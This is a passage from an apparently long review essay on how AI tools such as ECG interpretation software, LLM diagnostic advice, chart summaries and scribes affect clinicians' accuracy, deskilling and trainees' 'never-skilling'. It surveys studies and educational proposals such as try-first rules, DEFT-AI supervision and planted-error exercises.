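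These doctors seem to have caught more than half of the software's errors while working with real patients, even though the software was right about nine times out of ten. They did better than the mammogram experts, although heart rhythms and breast images are too different for a close comparison. The study also had to rely on what the doctors had written in the patients' records.

### Clinicians who ignore the printout

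Many doctors guard against errors in ECG software by distrusting it. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 British clinicians, from junior doctors to consultants (equivalent to American attendings). Most distrusted the software's interpretations. One emergency medicine consultant said that ignoring them is probably the first thing doctors learn about interpreting an ECG. A few used the software, mainly to compare its conclusion with their own.

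Beginners find it harder to distrust a computer's output. One junior doctor recalled an ECG on which the machine had printed "STEMI", a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. "For the life of me, I could not see the STEMI," the doctor said, and described being terrified. An experienced colleague might have dismissed the printout in seconds, but the junior doctor, who had read the tracing just as carefully, lacked the confidence to overrule the machine, much like the inexperienced radiologists who rated their own skill at two out of ten.

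The clinicians also worried about what would happen if AI simply gave doctors the diagnosis. One consultant feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation", and a junior doctor said there were worries that juniors who start out with such a system would never keep up certain skills. But the same consultant remarked that medicine always loses skills as technology develops, and some clinicians thought that software which highlighted the relevant part of a tracing could help teach students to read it.

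This fear was about future AI, which the clinicians expected to be much better than the printouts they distrusted. Doctors who ignore the printout still have to read every tracing themselves, so they keep practicing. With future AI, most said they wouldn't need to know how it reached its conclusions as long as it was accurate.

Errors in ECG software may have helped preserve doctors' skill at reading ECGs by giving them reasons to check its output. A more accurate tool would save doctors more work and give them fewer reasons to check. AI summaries are more like that tool, because a clinician can read many of them without noticing a mistake.

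The interviews were short, with a median length of 21 minutes, and the participants were clinicians who responded to an invitation or heard about the study from others. The researchers were also developing their own software for displaying ECGs. The interviews show what clinicians expect, but the researchers did not test whether the junior clinicians read ECGs worse than earlier generations had.

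### Written advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to spot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial to test whether doctors who know about this problem can resist it. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

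The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual references. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

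Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with the flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered the physicians' scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the participants consulted it, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

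The physicians in the trial had recently learned to question a model's output, but they still performed much worse when that output contained errors. This doesn't show that AI training doesn't work, as is sometimes claimed, because every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The control group also used AI, so some of the 14-point difference may be help that the second group didn't get rather than harm from bad advice.

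The clearest evidence on medical expertise, as distinct from knowledge of AI, comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, in which 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions. Only three were still residents, and 33 had finished residency at least four years earlier. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

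Overall, the AI raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers. In 48 cases, the physician first answered correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases.

Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These were experienced specialists who had read the sources as instructed, as hospitals ask clinicians to do when they use linked summaries. Verification failed either because they misjudged the source or because it really did seem to support a wrong answer.

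The researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so this comparison doesn't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to think the sources supported the AI's answer. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that adding links will make experts' checks reliable.

Doctors can also trust a model too little. Sánchez reviews a trial in which 50 American physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. An expert confident enough to reject bad advice may also reject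 good advice, so a hospital would not want its clinicians to overrule the AI as often as possible.

Clinicians follow bad advice from people too. Sánchez also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Clinicians who review a chart without AI already face this problem, since they read their colleagues' conclusions before reaching their own.

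### Deference and lasting loss

Expertise gives partial protection, and how much depends heavily on the task. If the figures from Dratsch and colleagues held in practice, very experienced radiologists would rate about 45 of every 100 cases correctly when the computer's suggestion was wrong, and inexperienced ones about 20. If the experts' skill decayed to the beginners' level, they would make about 25 more errors, on top of the 55 or so they already made with their skill intact. In the Milan study, the equivalent figures are 12 more errors on top of 30. The aneurysm study is the only one in which nearly all the harm would come from losing expertise.

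So with some tools, skilled clinicians may do more harm by deferring to the computer than they would add by later losing their skill. The comparison is rough because an expert who is out of practice, unlike a beginner, would still know a lot of medicine and would probably still be confident. That confidence might help her overrule a bad summary, or it might lead her to think she doesn't need to open the chart.

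Automation bias, or deference to a tool, is easy to confuse with a lasting loss of skill because both lead a doctor to miss errors. The British breast-screening readers could evidently still find the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, because they found far more of them when they worked alone. Readers who had lost the skill would have done badly without the AI too.

None of these experiments could have detected a lasting loss of skill. They compared doctors who were shown different computer output, mostly over a few hours, and didn't retest anyone unaided after months of regular use. The Milan study ran over several months, but it began with the unaided session and didn't repeat it at the end. The mammogram results are therefore not evidence of deskilling, however large the drops in accuracy.

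Decades of ECG software use haven't settled the question either. Doctors may read tracings less well than they would have without the software, but it is so common that researchers would struggle to find a comparable group who trained without it.

A clinician who has lost a skill needs practice, but one who defers to the computer may only need to see its output after forming their own judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians were more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before making up their minds, especially if it came with an explanation. The Milan researchers found a much smaller difference. Their radiologists switched to 33.9 percent of the altered recommendations even after reading the mammogram themselves, only slightly less than the share they followed when they saw the recommendations first.

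Reading the case before seeing the computer's output may therefore help less than expected, at least for radiologists choosing between neighboring categories. For charts, it would also take up most of the time a summary is supposed to save. Clinicians usually read a summary before the notes, or instead of them, so they see its conclusions before forming their own.

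## Trainees who use AI before they have the skill

The doctors in those experiments had mostly learned the task before a computer gave them wrong answers. An intern who starts work today may have AI summaries from her first day. Yuhe Ke, Nan Liu and colleagues argue in *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) that trainees like her could finish training without ever learning to reason through a case on their own.

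### How a trainee could miss out on a skill

Ke and colleagues start from the idea that trainees learn clinical reasoning by doing it, with effort and mistakes. An AI that supplies the answer lets trainees finish the task without that effort. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, applies the argument to dentistry and describes its theoretical basis, including research on "desirable difficulties", which are difficulties in practice that make learning last.

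Cottingham (2026) reports in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* that Ke and colleagues propose two other processes behind never-skilling. Trainees may not learn when to trust the AI and when to check it, and they may get worse at monitoring their own thinking and noticing when they are unsure. Both would make a resident worse at checking AI summaries. For example, if she doesn't know that a rising creatinine needs an explanation, a summary that gives only today's value will look complete to her.

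This resident can look competent while the AI is on. Her presentations at rounds are fluent because the summary is fluent, and an attending can't easily tell whether she found the kidney problem herself or read about it. Quinn argues that a program whose students advance on work that depends on AI may be producing never-skilled graduates without knowing it. Hospitals' data on AI use, such as Epic's count of 16 million summaries a month, won't reveal the problem either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data show how people use the skills they have, but not much about whether they are gaining new ones.

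Never-skilling may also be harder to reverse than deskilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* bases this prediction on memory research, which shows that people relearn something faster than they first learned it, even when they seem to have forgotten it completely. An attending who has stopped checking the medication log should pick up the habit again fairly quickly, but a doctor who never had it would have to learn it for the first time. The prediction comes from that paper, not from Ke and colleagues. Testing it would require a study that retrained both kinds of doctor and compared how fast they improved, because the two might get the same score on a single unaided test. Retraining may also be harder in practice because, by the time anyone notices the gap, the never-skilled doctor may have finished residency and have nobody assigned to teach her.

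Experienced doctors could be affected too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that doctors keep learning new patterns of disease throughout their careers, and that even a senior doctor is close to a beginner with a condition she has rarely seen. She is most likely to want AI help with such cases, but she would also learn the most from working them out herself.

This is a model of a risk, and Ke and colleagues have no direct causal evidence for it from clinical trainees, as Monnerat notes in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*. Quinn describes their early evidence as coming from outside clinical settings. Part of their theory could also support giving trainees summaries. Ke and colleagues draw on the finding that guidance that helps beginners can hinder experts, which implies that beginners need guidance, and a good summary might provide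 some.

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) questions whether the history of calculators is reassuring about AI, because AI is taking over judgment and interpretation as well as calculation. The paper describes fears in the 1960s that calculators would ruin students' mathematics, but schools adapted and students kept the core skills. Another difference is that teachers could see which skill the calculator replaced and kept testing it without one, whereas few residency programs test chart review.

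### Programmers learning a new library

In one of the most relevant experiments, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Most had at least four years of coding experience. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

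The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points instead of 17. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

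The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding what is wrong with code) and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own. Of the skills the quiz tested, debugging is the closest to verification. If the result carried over to charts, residents who learned with summaries might understand a note well when they read it but be worse at noticing errors in the record.

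Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
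| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the task scored about as well as people without it, while those who used it to avoid the work scored much worse. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable programmers who would have done well anyway.

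Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it. This fits Bainbridge's remark about operators who write down numbers without noticing them, and suggests that a resident wouldn't learn much by copying an AI summary onto her own sheet.

The people without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience, so experience didn't make up for missing the practice. Some of the AI group seem to have realized what they had missed, because they commented after the quiz that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. Residents who are never tested without AI summaries wouldn't get a similar warning.

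The session lasted about an hour, and the quiz came right after the tasks, so it measured what people had just picked up about one library. They had no reason to learn it beyond a flat fee of $150. A resident, however, sees the same kinds of problem for years and has many chances to learn what she missed the first time.

### Giving up sooner

AI help may also make people less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online, 1,058 of whom were included in the analysis. In each experiment, half the participants worked through a set of problems with a chatbot (GPT-5), and the other half worked alone. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any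 problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The sessions took about 10 to 15 minutes.

| Final three problems, no AI | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

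The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could meet that cutoff by asking the chatbot, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank to six points, or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

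The reading experiment is the most relevant to chart review, because both require readers to build up an understanding of a text. It was also the smallest, with 168 people in the analysis. Its passages came from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and all were far shorter and less repetitive than a patient's chart.

In the second fractions experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had mostly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as the people who had worked alone. The hints may not explain the difference, because the people who asked for them may already have been keener or better at fractions. That was probably true of the 37 people who were offered the chatbot but said they hadn't used it, even though the groups had done about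 equally well on the easy problems at the start. Those 37 solved 89 percent, well above the group that never had a chatbot, and the offer alone is unlikely to have improved their scores.

These adults can't have forgotten fractions in ten minutes. The people who worked alone got more practice, and those who lost the chatbot may have found the remaining problems tedious by comparison. Less effort could explain much of the drop, as with the Polish colonoscopy study. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would last an hour or build up over months, and they warn against treating the results as evidence about all tasks.

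A resident has much more at stake than a participant who gets paid either way, so she is less likely to skip a patient's medication log because it is tedious. But she has many reasons to skip part of the search at six in the morning, and she can do so without anyone noticing.

Longer studies in schools and universities have had similar results. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practiced mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version that was designed to guide students through the problems reduced the harm. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Barcaui that found lasting effects on undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

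### Medical students and an AI scribe

Studies of medical trainees are fewer, and most of them don't test what trainees can do alone afterward. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes*, Talwalkar and colleagues (2026) studied first-year students at Yale. All 104 students interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then had 48 hours to write a note. After submitting it, 47 volunteers received a note on the same encounter from an AI scribe, which is software that drafts a clinical note from a recording of the doctor and patient talking. They could use it to revise their own note. Older students scored both versions without knowing which was which.

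Raters scored ten parts of each note, and the revised notes were about as good as the originals on every part except the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient has come. The number of students with a fully acceptable chief complaint fell from 21 to 16, and the number with an unacceptable one rose from three to seven. To get full marks, students had to say how long the patient had had the symptom, and only eight of the 47 AI notes did so in that section. Talwalkar and colleagues think some students copied the AI's shorter wording and lost the detail. The decline could also be due to chance, because it was one of ten comparisons and its p-value was 0.05.

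The order of the steps severely limits what the study shows about learning. The students decided what mattered, organized the history and thought about the diagnosis before they saw the AI's version, so they did the work that trainees would miss in never-skilling. In a clinic, the scribe's draft comes first and the doctor edits it, so a student could skip most of that work. Talwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the order may explain why the AI had so little effect.

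The study also didn't test whether students could later write a note on a new patient without AI. It measured the quality of one revised note, which could be high even if the student had learned nothing from writing it. Some of the "human-only" notes may also have been written with AI, because students could use any resources. Two-thirds of the volunteers said the AI note would be helpful as a first draft, while about a fifth thought regular use might make it harder to learn to write a good note.

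### Radiology trainees who did better with AI

The results from radiology are more encouraging. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with an AI score available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI score always on the screen. The AI was more accurate than the average radiologist.

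Residents made smaller errors with the AI, and their scores were more consistent with each other. Agreement between residents rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 with the AI always visible, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they could choose whether to press a button to see the AI's output, they pressed it for 70 percent of the X-rays.

Once the AI was off by more than two points, the most that senior radiologists considered acceptable, the residents' errors at first grew along with the AI's. When it was off by more than three points, their errors stopped growing at the same rate, and the first-year residents resisted these large mistakes at least as well as the third-years. So the residents noticed absurd scores but tended to follow moderately wrong ones. A summary that leaves out a drug would be more like the moderate error, since nothing about it looks absurd.

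Savardi and colleagues present this as evidence that AI can help train residents. It is good evidence that residents work better with this AI, but nobody tested them without it afterward, so we can't tell from the study whether they learned anything. The closer agreement could hide a lack of skill, because a weak resident who copies the AI will agree with a strong one who checks it. The findings are compatible with the Polish colonoscopy results, because the residents were assessed while using AI and the Polish doctors while working without it. Cottingham's article mentions a study of radiology residents, apparently this one, as seeming to contradict the Polish results.

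Other studies have used AI more directly for teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with diagnostic software averaged 52 on a test afterward, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. With only four people in each group, the result is promising at best. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* covers two studies of medical students reading X-rays. In one, students who trained with AI on 100 cases got better at spotting hip fractures, especially if they had started out weak. In the other, students practiced on only 15 chest X-rays, and those with AI did no better than those without it. The beginners in the colonoscopy study by Orzeszko and colleagues also did better unaided after training with AI.

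These results count against any claim that AI always stops trainees from learning. But the trainees in these studies could get feedback on every case, which residents rarely get when they review charts. A student looking for a hip fracture, for example, sees the whole X-ray, can form a view in a few seconds, and can then compare it with the AI's. The benefits also may not last. Quinn cites a systematic review that found some improvement in detection but little evidence of lasting learning among dental students who used AI to find tooth decay on X-rays.

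### Trying before looking

Whether learners try the task before they see the answer best explains these mixed results. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that this matters more than where the help comes from. The Yale students wrote their own notes first, and the AI did them little harm. Most of the people who did worse in the fractions experiment had asked for answers. The programmers who fixed their own errors learned much more than those who gave the errors to the AI.

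Many medical educators already recommend that trainees try a case themselves before using AI. AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, describes teaching guidance that students should use their brain first and check AI second. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of a patient with chest pain, which has many possible causes. If AI always produces the first list of possible diagnoses, trainees practice checking that list but don't learn to make their own.

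The evidence that learners should try a task before seeing the AI's answer is weaker than the rule's popularity suggests. Neither Shen and Tamkin nor Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to try first or look first. They compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so differences between ways of using AI could reflect differences between the people who chose them. The two highest-scoring programmers in the AI group had the AI write the code before they asked how it worked. Two people prove very little, but their scores suggest that learners can also do the thinking after they see an answer. Trying first may work mainly because it makes the thinking hard to avoid.

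A better study would randomly assign trainees to see the AI's answer before or after their own attempt, then test everyone on new cases without AI. Talwalkar and colleagues call for studies that compare the two orders in this way.

Trainees' own impressions would be a poor substitute for that test. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases. With a chatbot's help, the clinicians felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

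### Two residents with the same patient

Suppose two interns review the man with pneumonia whose kidneys are failing. His AI summary lists a creatinine of 1.9 and leaves out the ibuprofen.

One intern reads the summary first, checks each statement through its link, finds them all correct, and presents the patient accurately at rounds. This gives her practice in looking up facts, which most final-year students can already do, but not in asking why the creatinine is 1.9, because she first saw the number as one item in a finished account of the patient. If the attending asks about it, she may go back and find the ibuprofen, and she will probably remember the lesson, but if nobody asks, she has no way to know she missed anything.

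The intern could also question the summary herself, as the two best programmers did with their code. This is probably harder with a chart, because the programmers had a complete solution and could ask about every line, while the intern has to think to ask about something missing from the summary.

The other intern reads the chart first. She spends six minutes on the labs, the fluid balance, the medication log and yesterday's note, and writes down what she thinks is going on. Then she opens the summary and compares it with her notes. If she found the ibuprofen that the summary left out, she learns that a summary can omit a drug that matters. If she missed an old drug allergy that the summary includes, she finds out within minutes. This gives her some of the feedback that ordinary chart review lacks, and she might learn faster than residents did before AI.

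Trying first only works if the intern treats the AI summary as a second opinion. If she treats it as the answer key, she might see that it leaves out the ibuprofen and decide that the drug wasn't important. That would be mis-skilling, even though she had tried first. Some of the Yale students seem to have done something similar, leaving out the duration of a symptom because the AI's version did.

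The second intern also saves no time, and she has several more patients to see before eight. As a realistic compromise, she could review the last two days of labs, fluids and drugs before opening the summary, and rely on the summary for the years of old notes that would otherwise go unread. She would still practice connecting a rising creatinine to its cause, but she would get much less practice searching a long history, where a summary saves the most time and she is least likely to notice what it has left out.

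The first intern's routine isn't entirely new either, since clinicians have long started from a colleague's note. Residents have still learned to review charts, though not very well. They may have learned because copied and outdated notes left them much to work out for themselves. An AI summary that is shorter, clearer and usually right leaves them less to work out.

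## What residency programs worry about and what they require

Residents already use AI heavily, and their programs are still working out rules for it. The AAMC reports that more than 80 percent of US physicians told the American Medical Association (AMA) in 2026 that they used AI in their work, over twice the share in 2023. There seems to be no national count of how many residents use AI chart summaries.

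The best figures on residents are for AI scribes. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites an evaluation of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centers. Clinicians who adopted a scribe spent an average of 13 fewer minutes in the record per eight hours of scheduled work, while residents spent 94 fewer. Residents are unlikely to refuse a tool that could get them home an hour and a half earlier. In a separate pilot at Yale, about nine in ten of the 47 trainees adopted the scribe, and they rated their mental workload at 43 out of 100 after two months, down from 56.

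New interns will also be used to AI when they start. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a slide deck for hospital doctors who teach, cites a 2026 survey in which 88.7 percent of US medical students used ChatGPT and 31.6 percent reported any formal teaching on AI.

Kimberly Lomis, who leads work on medical education at the AMA, is fairly relaxed about this. She says in *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* (Garvey, 2025) that very few of the residents she talks to use AI to get a quick answer, and that most use it for administrative work or to test their ideas. But residents may not tell a senior educator when they have read only the summary.

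### What residents learn by writing

Educators have written much more about AI that drafts notes than about AI that summarizes charts. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* (Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman, 2026) describes writing a note as an exercise in organizing your thoughts, finding gaps in your knowledge and communicating with colleagues. A resident who has to explain in writing why a patient's creatinine rose may realize that she doesn't know. If the draft already says "acute kidney injury, continue to monitor", she can sign it without finding that out.

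Some educators also fear that doctors will know their patients less well. Chen, Leung and Bajra (2026), in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, suggest that describing a visit in your own words helps you remember the patient, and that delegating the note may weaken that memory. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* raises the same concern and recommends scribes that ask the doctor to confirm or refine key conclusions before adding them to the note.

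Research outside medicine offers some support for this. Raka and colleagues point to the generation effect, the finding that people learn information better by producing it than by reviewing it. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that people who write essays with a language model remember less of their own text. Neither finding is about patients, and a doctor who has examined a patient can remember the examination as well as the note.

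The notes that educators want to protect often showed little thought. Residents in the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied copied most of the text in their notes. A resident who would have copied yesterday's plan doesn't do much less thinking when AI drafts the note.

Discharge summaries matter more for chart review than scribe notes do. A resident can check a scribe's draft against her own memory of the conversation. But to write the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes the whole stay, she has to go back through days of notes, results and drug changes, including those from before she took over the patient. Few other routine tasks require reading a chart from end to end. When software drafts the hospital course, as at the Groningen hospital, she loses practice at reading charts as well as writing.

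### A survey about worry

In June 2026, several news outlets reported that most American clinicians were worried about losing skills to AI, based on figures from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses, recruited through online panels, from March 11 to 14. When asked "How concerned are you about deskilling?", 77 percent of the doctors and 70 percent of the nurses said they were concerned. With samples this small, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

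Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes these clinicians as worried about losing their own skills, but the question they were asked doesn't specify whose skills. A senior doctor could be confident in her own skills but worried about her interns'. The published figures also don't separate residents from other doctors.

Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a reference that many doctors use to look up treatments. Its press release (2026) names UpToDate as a trusted place to check AI answers, so the company benefits if clinicians are nervous about AI. That interest may have influenced the choice of survey questions, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

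The survey measures worry, which news coverage can raise as easily as anything clinicians notice in themselves. Respondents' other answers suggest that many weren't very worried about their own judgment. Seventy-three percent were at least somewhat confident that they could tell, without consulting another source, whether an AI answer was clinically valid. Many doctors with that sort of confidence would have been mistaken in the experiments where the computer output was wrong.

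### Learning to write before using AI

The most common proposal is to have trainees show they can write a good note before they use AI to draft one. The internal medicine residency at Johns Hopkins tried AI scribes with 48 residents, who produced nearly 1,000 notes over six months. The team then proposed seven practices in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, warning that without them "trainees may become passive editors rather than active authors of care".

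AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), a summary for ophthalmology teachers, describes practices that include mastering documentation before using AI, editing every AI draft, and using visit transcripts to give residents more realistic feedback. Chen and colleagues also want residents to learn to watch for hallucinations and for bias, such as stigmatizing language.

In HealthTech's *Training the Next Generation of Clinicians in the EHR* (2026), Gabrielle Mayer of New York University also says students should first learn to write notes unaided, and that teachers can then use a scoring guide to decide who is ready for AI. karimhannamd's newsletter *Episode 64* (2026) describes a family medicine program that has tried something similar with its eight interns. The program's guide covers clinical reasoning, documentation, awareness of the wider system, accountability and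 self-awareness. Interns have to reach the second level in all five on the scale that US residency programs already use. Faculty advisors judged them partly by reviewing a note, and found all eight ready after six months.

That is an easy and fair way to decide who gets a scribe, and the program can defend it to residents who have to wait. But because everyone passed, the pilot doesn't show that the guide can identify an intern who isn't ready.

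None of this evidence shows that writing first preserves a skill. Raka and colleagues write that no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in AI-drafted notes, or whether they still develop the reasoning skills that note writing used to build. The closest test of the proposal is Talwalkar and colleagues' study of Yale students who wrote their own notes before seeing an AI version, and their notes changed little. Nine of the 12 students with the weakest notes improved after seeing the AI's version, while eight of the strongest got worse. Some of that is probably regression to the mean. It would be useful to know whether the weaker students wrote better notes the next time, without AI.

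The main drawback of a waiting period is the time interns don't save. If an intern would save 94 minutes a day, six months of writing by hand adds up to a lot of lost time, and it falls in the year when residents are slowest and most tired. Mandatory editing takes less time, but it's hard to enforce. A resident can change two words in a draft she has barely read, and a good draft may need no changes.

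Learning to write notes teaches some chart review. An intern who writes a progress note by hand has to look up the morning's labs and decide which ones matter. But she can write an acceptable note about today without knowing what happened three years ago or opening the medication log. A program could certify her as ready to use AI without having watched her review a chart.

Shafazand and colleagues propose that learners form their own assessment and plan before they see any AI draft. This would apply better to chart summaries, where learners would read the recent record first. They also recommend that interns compare their own notes with AI drafts side by side early in the first year, and that hospitals keep a record of residents' edits. Their paper lists an affiliation with Suki.AI, which sells a scribe, though these recommendations would, if anything, slow the use of scribes.

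### Questioning a resident about a summary

DEFT-AI is a way for supervisors to turn a trainee's use of AI into a lesson. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) proposed it in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI. Medical educators have adopted it quickly. For example, AAAAI's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026) recommends it to people who train allergy specialists.

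Suppose an intern uses an AI summary to present the man with pneumonia. She reports that his pneumonia is improving on antibiotics, his creatinine is 1.9, and she plans to continue his treatment.

The attending starts with the diagnosis step and asks her to explain her reasoning aloud. He also asks which tool she used, what she asked it, and whether it added to her thinking or replaced it. A chart summary may have no prompt to discuss, because the hospital has fixed the instructions, so he asks which parts of the chart the software read. She says she started from the summary and isn't sure.

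The attending then asks what evidence supports her account of the patient, what counts against it, and how she checked the summary. She says she opened every link and that each statement matched its source. This is true, and it might satisfy a busy attending, but her account still omits the ibuprofen.

According to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a paper summary, supervisors can ask learners to present a case without AI to see whether they rely on it too much. For instance, an attending might ask a resident to go back to the chart and explain a creatinine of 1.9 herself. She would find that it was 1.1 at admission, then open the medication log and see ibuprofen and lisinopril.

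When giving feedback, the attending first asks her what she thinks she should have done differently, then gives his own view. He then teaches her about drugs that harm the kidneys when taken together, and about software that reads notes but not medication logs.

Finally, he recommends how she should use AI from now on. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, suggest asking whether the learner should keep using AI in such cases, and whether she needs direct or indirect supervision. He might tell her to present labs, fluids and drugs from the chart for the next two weeks, and to use the summary only for older history.

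DEFT-AI trains chart review when used this way, but it depends on the attending noticing that the creatinine needs an explanation. An attending who prepared for rounds by reading the same summary may not know that the creatinine was 1.1 two days ago. Abdulnour and colleagues expect many supervisors to be learning about AI alongside their trainees. That is fine for questions about prompts, but it's a bigger problem if nobody on the team has read the chart.

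They also describe a "centaur" method, recommended for complex cases, in which the doctor hands low-risk tasks to AI and keeps control of important judgments. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* gives summarizing data as an example of a low-risk task. That may be reasonable for a table of vaccinations, but a summary of this patient's chart that omits the ibuprofen would mislead even a doctor with excellent judgment. Programs that adopt the method for chart summaries should probably drop that example.

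Abdulnour and colleagues developed DEFT-AI from a review of more than 70 publications and did not run a trial of it. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students failed to catch wrong answers from a language model. That study is evidence that trainees need help, but it doesn't show that DEFT-AI's kind of questioning works.

Ochsner's slides reduce the method to three questions per presentation: what the resident asked the AI, how she verified the answer, and how it changed her thinking. At the suggested three minutes per presentation, a team with 12 patients would spend 36 minutes on these questions, although they are meant to replace existing habits. An attending could instead pick two patients a day and ask the resident to present them straight from the chart. This would take less time and be harder to pass just by checking links.

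### Planted errors

Trainees could also practice on AI output that contains known mistakes. Raka and colleagues describe an exercise in which a student interviews an actor while an AI scribe listens, then corrects a draft with planted omissions, inaccuracies and invented statements. Early drafts contain one type of error, and later drafts contain subtler errors. Teachers record how many errors of each type the student finds and whether the student corrects them properly.

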